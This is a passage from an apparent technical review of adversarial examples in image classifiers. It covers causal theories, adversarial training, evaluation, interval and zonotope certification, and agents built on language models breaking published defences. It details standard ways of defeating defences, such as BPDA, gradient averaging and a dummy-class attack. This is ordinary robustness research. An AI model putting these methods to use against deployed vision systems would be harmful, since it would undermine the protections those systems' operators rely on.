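Ford and colleagues compared this linear prediction with the nearest mistakes PGD could find on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most of the results were close to it. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The predicted distance to the nearest such mistake was 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack free to target any wrong label found another mistake at only 0.024, so noise tests for one kind of mistake can miss a much closer mistake of another kind.

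The relationship also failed for the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples. That network resisted small changes better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to its strongly nonlinear boundary. Even where the formula works, it explains adversarial examples only in terms of mistakes in noise, which still need an explanation.

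### Fragile features that really predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn faint patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see, and an attacker can reverse those patterns with small changes to the image.

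Their best-known experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain real information about the classes. It has four steps:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class at random, such as cat.
2. Change the image slightly so that an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store the changed image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on unchanged images with their correct labels.

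The new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have done little better than guessing. In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. A network that relied on visible dog features would call real dogs cats, but accuracy on unchanged images was still 43.7%.

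In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until a robust network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. A network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images was substantially robust. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Because only the data had changed, this is evidence that the network design or the training method alone does not explain the fragility.

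The theory also predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between networks, since separate networks should find the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

Part of the 63.3% accuracy could come from visible features if the attack also nudged those towards the new label. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for only a small amount of accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran raised a more basic objection. He constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues accept that these bugs exist and claim only that fragile features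 are one cause of adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can be vulnerable too.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

If fragile features help a classifier, ignoring them may make it less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies this trade-off in a simple mathematical model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

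With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time, which makes it a much better predictor than the reliable feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 cannot turn the reliable feature from +1 to −1, but can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features is then right only 0.13% of the time, while a classifier that uses only the reliable feature stays at 95%.

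No clever combination of the features avoids the conflict. In clean data, the reliable feature and the weak features point to different labels about 5% of the time, and the weak ones are then nearly always right. Under attack, they disagree about 95% of the time, and the reliable one is right. The classifier cannot tell the two situations apart. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it must side with the weak features in at least four-fifths of the disagreements, and the same choice is wrong under attack. Its accuracy there is at most 19%. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has an accuracy under this attack of at most

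δ · p / (1 − p)

The conflict depends on the reliable feature sometimes being wrong when only the fragile features reveal the label. If the reliable feature were always right (p = 1), it alone would give perfect accuracy with or without the attack. The attacker must also be strong enough to reverse the fragile features without changing the true label.

Ordinary training can produce a fragile classifier even when accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but standard losses lead to an accurate, fragile one. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) studied a linear model with several groups of features. They found that defending some directions reduces accuracy, while defending others does not. An observed loss of accuracy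 in a robust image network is therefore weak evidence of an unavoidable trade-off, because the network may have had too little data or too few parameters.

### The need for more data and larger networks

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. Their main model has two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre, with the two centres opposite each other. For example, each input could have 10,000 values, with each centre at +1 or −1 in every position and noise with a standard deviation of 5 in each value.

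A single training example is then enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier can use the example as its weights, with the signs reversed if it comes from the negative class. On a new input, the score for the correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost always positive. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1. An attacker who changes each input value by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or slightly more than 10,000, which makes the classifier wrong about half the time. Averaging 25 training examples cuts the standard deviation of the noise in each weight to 1 and the average size of the weights to about 1.2. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 2,900, so the classifier is robust.

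Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning method can do much better in this model. The number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as ε²√d, although one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. But the size of this gap depends on the data. In a second model, with two-valued inputs, rounding each input to the nearer value removed the need for extra examples.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a similar result for the size of the network. Take n training examples in d dimensions with partly random labels. A network with p parameters that fits them more closely than the randomness allows for must, under mild conditions, have a slope somewhere of at least about

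√(nd / p)

About n parameters can be enough to fit the labels of n training examples, but the network's slope is then at least about √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Keeping the slope from growing with d takes about nd parameters, which for MNIST is 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million. This is a rough figure because the theorem leaves out constant factors and digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. A large network can still have steep slopes, and a steep slope may not be near a real image.

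### Superposition

The theories so far cover little of what happens inside the network. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from any given input, the network can store many more in directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap, activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others, which is called interference. If a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, an attacker who raises all 50 by 0.05 shifts the target's reading by 0.25.

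Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present from always to 10% of the time. Networks trained on rarer features stored more of them per dimension and were more vulnerable to attack, apart from one dip where features pointed in opposite directions along the same line. They then trained toy networks on adversarial examples, which reduced the networks' vulnerability and the number of features they stored. Superposition and vulnerability therefore seem to affect each other, although making features rarer also changes the test inputs.

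For ResNet18, an image network, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody had a way to change superposition directly in a real network. They measured superposition indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's values from a few features in a long list. The autoencoder should do worse when features overlap more, and it rebuilt the values of robust networks more accurately. PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage of the network. Both results fit the theory, but a robust network's values could be easier to rebuild for another reason, such as the network ignoring fine detail in the image.

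Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more exact predictions. In toy classifiers with three times as many classes as dimensions, they used the overlaps between class directions to calculate the most damaging change to an input. The cosine similarity between the calculated changes and those PGD found was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0. When they gave every class its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Transfer between separately trained networks depended on whether they arranged their features alike. The transfer rate rose from 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated to 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

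They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. For each attack, they measured how the scores changed for classes other than the original and the target, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-unit layer but only 0.16 with a ten-unit layer, which has enough units for all ten classes. The two-unit networks were also less accurate on clean images, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%.

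These correlations describe the form of successful attacks, but not how much of a real network's vulnerability would disappear without superposition. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary. The theory is also compatible with much of what Ilyas and colleagues found, since correlations in the data can give separate networks the same overlaps. The two theories differ on whether a feature is fragile because of the pattern in the image or because of how the network stores it.

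### Whether robust networks see as people do

If ordinary networks fail because they use patterns people cannot see, a robust network might be left with the features people use. But adversarial changes can also affect people who see a picture only briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made changes that fooled a group of image networks and showed the pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. The participants chose between two labels, such as cat and dog, and made more mistakes on the changed pictures. Turning the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture made it much less effective, so the mistakes were not just due to lower image quality.

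In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. People and networks seem to share some sensitivities, but to very different degrees. People showed a slight bias when forced to choose between two pictures, whereas a network may confidently give an altered picture a new label.

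Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four disagreed, with one favouring "lion" and the other "race car", for example. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

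On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The design guarantees that the four classifiers average 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with each choice. The finding is that none of the four consistently matched people better than the others did.

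Another 17 robust networks allow a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with participants significantly more often.

Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary networks, so their results cannot show whether robust training brought the classifiers closer to human judgement. It may have, because in earlier work they cite on MNIST and CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. But robust training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of natural images, and the generated pictures could be farther away.

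## Experiments in training networks to resist attack

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples generated against its current weights. It is the most successful defence without a proof of robustness, and the leading networks on RobustBench all use it. The best CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify more than a quarter of the test images when each pixel value may change by up to 8 levels out of 255, and robust networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones on unchanged images.

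### Training on one-step attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its FGSM version:

½ · L(x) + ½ · L(x + ε · sign(g))

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy generated new adversarial examples throughout training, using the network's current weights. A maxout network trained this way misclassified 17.9% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at ε = 0.25, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary one. Its error rate on unaltered digits also fell, from 1.14% to 0.78%. But when the network did misclassify an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

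Training on random noise of the same size did not help. The error rate on FGSM digits was 86.2% after training with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25. Random noise rarely gives the network a difficult input to learn from.

For a linear model with two classes, the effect of adversarial training can be written down exactly. If m is the margin on the original input and the weights are w1 to wn, the worst change within ε lowers the margin to

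m − ε · (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)

With the 3,072 equal weights of the earlier example, a margin of 2 falls to about 1.04. Every weight adds to the attacker's power whether or not it helps classification, so training on the reduced margin favours weights that help enough to offset this. The pressure on the weights fades once the reduced margin is well above zero, because the loss is then almost flat. An ordinary penalty on large weights applies however large the margin is, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that even a very small one stopped their maxout network from fitting the training digits.

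### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as two nested problems. If θ stands for the network's weights and S(x) for the perturbation set around x, training should find

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner problem belongs to the attacker, who looks for the changed image with the highest loss. The outer problem is ordinary training on whatever the attacker finds. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use settings that are typical for CIFAR-10:

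1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with ten PGD steps of 2/255 each, staying within 8/255 of the original.
3. Calculate the loss on the attacked images, using the correct labels.
4. Move the weights a small step against the gradient of that loss, then repeat with the next batch.

Step 4 changes the weights but keeps the attacked images fixed, even though the attack would produce different images for different weights. Danskin's theorem, a result about the slopes of maximised functions, justifies this if PGD has found the true maximum and there is only one. In practice PGD finds a good local maximum, so the loop lowers an estimate that may be below the true worst-case loss. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on that loss, or an approximation of one.

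The method worked much better than anything before it. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, while their ordinary networks lost nearly all their accuracy under PGD alone. The method also needed much more computation, since ten attack steps and one weight update take about eleven gradient calculations per image, compared with one for ordinary training.

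### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training needs only two gradient calculations per image, which makes it attractive for large networks, but it can fail suddenly. Accuracy under both FGSM and PGD attacks rises for a while, then accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero within a few passes through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

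This happens because FGSM checks only one point in the perturbation set. Training can lower the loss there by making the network robust, or by changing the loss surface so that the gradient at the original image leads to a harmless point. Either can produce the same training loss.

The two-unit network from the earlier sections shows part of the problem. With c = 10, FGSM moves the input to (3, 4), where the margin is 3, and misses the mistake at (3, −2), where the margin is −1. At (3, 4) the second unit is off, so training on that point cannot change the second unit's weight. Suppose training reduces the weight on the first unit from 1 to 0.1. The margin at (3, 4) rises to 9.3, so the training appears to have worked, but the margin at (3, −2) rises only to −0.1, and the network still gets that point wrong.

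Using more attack steps usually prevents the collapse but takes more computation. Remedies that need less computation include starting FGSM from a random point, penalising the network when its gradient changes direction over a short distance, and stopping training when accuracy under PGD falls on held-out images. *ZeroGrad* (2021) proposes a different fix. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, even where the gradient is close to zero and a little curvature would reverse its sign. The ZeroGrad method leaves out the pixels with the smallest gradients, and a related method, MultiGrad, leaves out those whose gradient changes sign between several random points nearby. Networks trained with ZeroGrad and MultiGrad kept 43.5% and 44.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, about the same as the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, although the network designs differ.

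A collapsed network can look robust if it is tested only with FGSM. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compares the accuracies of a range of networks under FGSM and AutoAttack. The two accuracies rose and fell together for most networks. The exceptions included the two networks trained with single-step methods at a radius of 16/255, whose gradients no longer pointed towards adversarial examples.

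PGD training has a gradual problem called robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks and then declines, even though the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays steady. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the error on adversarial digits kept changing after the error on clean digits levelled off, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training.

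### Better losses, larger networks and synthetic images

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the training loss in two. An input fails under attack either because the network already gets it wrong, or because the network gets it right but a mistake lies within reach. TRADES has a term for each:

L(x, y) + β · max over x′ in S(x) of D( p(x), p(x′) )

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unchanged images, while the second rewards giving the same answer throughout the perturbation set, whether or not it is correct. A larger β makes the network's answers more stable but lowers its accuracy on unchanged images. A later method, MART, puts extra weight on images the network misclassifies.

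The choice of loss has a fairly small effect on accuracy. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with each method. Plain PGD training gave 84.2% accuracy on clean images and 49.4% on attacked ones, TRADES gave 82.3% and 50.8%, and MART gave 81.9% and 53.0%.

More training images helped much more, as expected from the theory of Schmidt and colleagues. The extra images come from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and then create new pictures from pure noise. For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model can learn from the original 50,000 training images alone, so the classifier gets millions of new examples without anyone collecting more photographs. Huang and colleagues compiled results for several networks, all measured with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. In the names of the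 WideResNets, a standard family of image networks, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

| Network | Synthetic images | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 94.4% | 71.3% |

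The networks trained on more images also trained for longer, but the extra time alone does not explain their improvement. With 1 million images, doubling the training time raised accuracy under attack by only 0.6 points. Adding images raised accuracy on clean images as well as under attack, so part of the apparent conflict between the two came from a shortage of data.

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues extended this approach in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They fitted curves that predict attacked accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the synthetic data. Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% attacked accuracy. The curves level off near 90%. The team estimated that people would do no better on the attacked images, because some changes within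 8/255 leave a tiny picture that no longer clearly shows its original class, which would make 100% the wrong target at this radius.

Huang and colleagues also used a frozen diffusion model to guide training. They trained the classifier so that its internal values for an attacked image resembled the diffusion model's internal values for a slightly noisy copy of the original. Without synthetic images, this raised a WideResNet-34-10's accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% on clean images and from 55.3% to 57.7% under attack. The gains were smaller for the vision transformer trained with 50 million synthetic images, which reached 95.1% on clean images and 72.0% under attack. When they replaced the diffusion model with a network trained to classify noisy images, accuracy under attack fell slightly below that of training without a guide. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning to generate images,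 not just from exposure to noise.

Their results also show that better resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. The enlarged WideResNet trained with 50 million images did better under the ℓ∞ attack than the smaller one trained with 20 million, but slightly worse under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5 (69.8% compared with 70.3%). The best of their ℓ∞-trained networks reached 73.7% under that ℓ2 attack, below the 76.4% average of the 20 networks RobustBench lists for that test, many of which are years older.

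### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new robust network with earlier robust networks, so readers cannot tell how much clean accuracy the new network lost by being trained for robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The gap in clean accuracy depends on which ordinary networks serve as the baseline. The table gives the average gap for each baseline in percentage points.

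| Test | Robust networks | Against the best ordinary network | Against the median | Against the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 |

Someone choosing a network may care most about how robust networks compare with the best ordinary one, since nobody has to use an old design. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust networks under the ℓ∞ attack were on average 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network, which gets 99.5% right. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the gap was 21.2 points.

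The last column gives the closest estimate of the effect of adversarial training itself, but it is still rough. Bunzel took the accuracies of ordinarily trained networks from published results instead of training new ones. For 94 of the 184 networks with a match, no figure existed for the same design, so he used the figure for a related design. Restricting the comparison to exact matches reduced the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points. The training data also differ. One network on the ℓ2 list is 0.2 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but the counterpart is smaller and was trained without the synthetic images. Measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training properly would require training the same network twice on the same data, once with the attack and once without.

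According to VanillaBench, the most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack. The figure under attack comes from AutoAttack alone and is too high.

### Defences that looked stronger than they were

That network is the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues with an added operator, which replaces small deviations from a feature's average with the average itself. Amini and colleagues introduced the operator in *MeanSparse* (2024). It needs no further adversarial training, and it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the gradient vanishes wherever the operator flattens a feature. An attacker can keep the operator when running the network and use a smooth substitute when calculating gradients, a technique known as BPDA. Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced accuracy to 73.10%, lower than without the operator.

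RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced, and in April 2026 the unmodified network from 2024 was first and the modified one second. The operator's gain also disappeared on CIFAR-100, where it had raised accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78% under AutoAttack before a BPDA attack brought the figure down to 42.25%. The leading ImageNet figure in VanillaBench, 62.12%, also comes from testing a network with this operator under AutoAttack.

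Defences that hide their gradients have misled researchers for years. For example, a defence might round every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. A tiny change to a grey pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. BPDA gets round this by ignoring the rounding only when it calculates the gradient. For randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over repeated runs, as in the tests by Croce and Hein. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such methods on nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven relied on hidden gradients, and the attacks succeeded against all seven.

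Designers of later defences often tested them against what they called adaptive attacks, meaning attacks that took the defence into account. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen of these defences and broke all of them. Designers who have spent months on a defence may not look very hard for an attack that breaks it.

AutoAttack can also overestimate a defence's robustness. Some defences pair each class with a "dummy" class and count an image as correct if the network puts it in either one. A standard attack lowers the score of the true class, so the image moves into the dummy class and still counts as correct. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), an attack that pushes the image away from both classes at once reduced the accuracy of one such defence on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% under AutoAttack to 31.3%.

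Randomised defences are especially hard to judge. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with an added front end that resisted PGD and all of AutoAttack's gradient attacks because their gradients were uninformative. The Square Attack could still break these networks, but it failed when the researchers combined several of them and picked among them at random. AutoAttack's version for randomised networks contains only gradient attacks, so it would miss the problem.

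*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports 76.6% attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a randomised network that had no adversarial training, which would put it ahead of every network on RobustBench. The figure comes from the randomised version of AutoAttack, with each gradient averaged over 20 runs. Averaging removes the noise from a gradient, but it cannot make an uninformative gradient useful.

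### Language-model agents as attackers

Breaking a defence takes an expert's time, and experts never try to break most defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could do it. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code, got 51 implementations running, and added 24 cleanly written ones from a self-study course. An agent had to produce adversarial images for each defence, and it succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on unmodified images.

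In the version from March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31 of the 51 real defences correctly, obtained usable gradients for 22 and broke 11, or 21%. Much of the difficulty came from messy research code. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. In the version published that July, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and that several agents together broke 37%. Agents built on the much stronger models of 2026 can probably break more.

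A defence that survived one of these agents may have done so only because its code was old. The agents' successful attacks are more informative, because anyone can check that an adversarial image stays within the limit and changes the label.

### Planting weak spots on purpose

Attacked accuracy is an average over test images, and two networks with the same average may have very different weak spots. Jung and Szyller look for these weak spots by adding canaries, a term from privacy research for training examples inserted to see how a network treats them.

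They first use a reference network to find the 1% of training images that seem easiest to attack, and change the label of each to the next most likely class, so a picture of a cat might now be labelled "dog". They then train a new network with one of the usual robust training methods. If the new network classifies that picture as a dog, they use PGD to look for a change of at most 8/255 that makes the network classify it as a cat.

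| Training method | Ordinary attacks that succeed | Canaries learned | Learned canaries turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

Ordinary attacks succeed about equally often against all three methods. The large advantage of TRADES in the last column arises mostly because that column counts only the canaries each network had learned. Out of all canaries, the attack turned back about 61% under PGD training, 71% under MART and 63% under TRADES.

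The canaries have wrong labels, come from places where the network was already unsure, and are surrounded in the training data by correctly labelled images of the same kind, so it is not surprising that a small change restores the right answer. The 91.1% figure therefore does not mean that an attacker could fool the network on nine images out of ten. The audit is useful for finding how small a change is enough to defeat a training method at its weakest points. Under PGD training, a change of 4/255, half the usual limit, was enough to change the network's answer for 61% of the learned canaries. Jung and Szyller also tried the audit on two certified defences, and the network's answer did not change for any canary within its certified radius.

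### What a credible evaluation contains

An evaluation must start with a fixed perturbation set and an attacker who has full knowledge of the defence, including any randomness, rounding or extra classes. AutoAttack is a sensible first test. After that, someone, preferably not the designer, should build an attack specific to the defence that can get through or around every part that blocks the gradient. RobustBench invites such attacks on the networks it lists, which is how the MeanSparse figures were corrected.

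Several quick checks can reveal hidden gradients. A robust network should lose little accuracy when a stronger attack replaces a weaker one, so a large drop from FGSM to PGD suggests hidden gradients. An attack that doesn't use gradients should not succeed more often than one that does. Accuracy should also fall to zero when the radius is large enough to turn any image into any other, and if it doesn't, the attack is failing.

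The reliability of a robustness measurement also depends on the number of test images and the effort spent attacking each one. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses 2,500 images (a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set), 40 attack steps instead of 100, and AutoAttack without FAB. With that many images, an attacked accuracy of 70% has a margin of sampling error of about 1.8 points either way. This is small enough for detecting large effects, but it is larger than the 0.6-point gap between the two leading networks on RobustBench.

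Finally, researchers should report the clean accuracy of the same network trained on the same data without the defence, and release the code and weights so that others can attack the defence. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

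## Proofs that bound a network's output

To prove a network robust at an input, a verifier has to cover the whole perturbation set S(x) at once and show that the smallest margin in it is positive:

min over x′ in S(x) of [ score of the correct class − highest other score ]

Finding this minimum exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, so it can take far too long for a large network. It is much easier to calculate a lower bound, which is a number guaranteed to be no higher than the minimum. An attack gives a limit on the other side:

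lower bound ≤ true minimum ≤ margin at any point an attack has tried

If the lower bound is positive, so is the true minimum, and the network is robust at that input. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, because either the network makes a mistake somewhere in the set or the bound is too loose.

The two-unit network from the earlier sections shows both cases. Its margin is c − h1 − 2·h2, and its minimum over the square is at a corner because both ReLUs enter with a minus sign. The margins at the four corners are c, c − 1, c − 7 and c − 11, so the true minimum is c − 11. This is positive when c = 12 and negative when c = 10, but the interval and linear bounds calculated below are negative for both. Real networks mix positive and negative weights over many layers, so checking corners does not work for them.

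### Intervals

Interval bound propagation calculates a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each pair of limits as a centre μ and a radius r. For a layer with weights W and biases b, the new values are

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W|r

where |W| is the table of weights with the minus signs removed. The limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the verifier simply applies it to both limits.

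In the small network, the inputs have centres 0 and 1 and radii 3 and 3. The sum z1 = x1 + x2 has centre 1 and radius 6, so it lies between −5 and 7. The difference z2 = x1 − x2 has centre −1 and radius 6, so it lies between −7 and 5. After the ReLUs, h1 is between 0 and 7 and h2 is between 0 and 5. The margin is therefore at least c − 7 − 2·5 = c − 17, which is −5 when c = 12.

This bound is too low because it combines two values that cannot occur together. The first unit reaches 7 only at the corner (3, 4), and the second reaches 5 only at (3, −2). Interval arithmetic does not track which inputs produce which values, and in a deep network the resulting errors build up from layer to layer.

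Gowal and colleagues avoid one such error at the output. A verifier that bounds two scores separately and then subtracts the bounds may use a different input for each score. They instead subtract the two scores' rows of weights in the last layer, which cancels anything the scores share, and then bound the difference directly.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of what different values have in common. It represents every value as a constant plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The inputs of the small network become x1 = 3e1 and x2 = 1 + 3e2, so

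z1 = 1 + 3e1 + 3e2

z2 = −1 + 3e1 − 3e2

Linear layers lose no precision in this form. Adding the two lines gives z1 + z2 = 6e1, which is at most 6, whereas the intervals would allow 7 + 5 = 12.

A ReLU is harder to represent. If the lower limit l on its input is at least 0, it passes the input on unchanged, and if the upper limit u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. A unit with l < 0 < u is unstable, and its graph bends at zero, so no single line can match it. The zonotope encloses the graph in a parallelogram between two lines of slope u/(u − l), and adds one noise term for each unstable ReLU to give the position between the lines. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes this construction.

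For the small network, the zonotope gives a lower bound of −1.5 when c = 12, much better than −5. But its upper bound is 17.25, while intervals give 12, which is exact. As the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out, the parallelogram includes negative outputs, which a ReLU cannot produce. A verifier can use both methods and keep the tighter lower bound and the tighter upper bound.

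Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, built a zonotope verifier called DeepZ. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, it verified 97% of the test cases at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, in an average of 133 seconds.

### Linear relaxation

The two lines around a ReLU can have different slopes. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses the lower line separately from the upper one. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly, an equivalent analysis for ReLU networks.

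The upper line follows from the shape of the graph. A ReLU is flat and then bends upwards, so the lowest straight line that stays above it from l to u joins its two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). That line rises by u over a distance of u − l:

upper line = u(z − l) / (u − l)

For the lower line, any αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. When z is negative, αz is at most 0, and when z is positive, αz is at most z. CROWN picks the slope that leaves the smallest area between the line and the graph. That area is

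α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2

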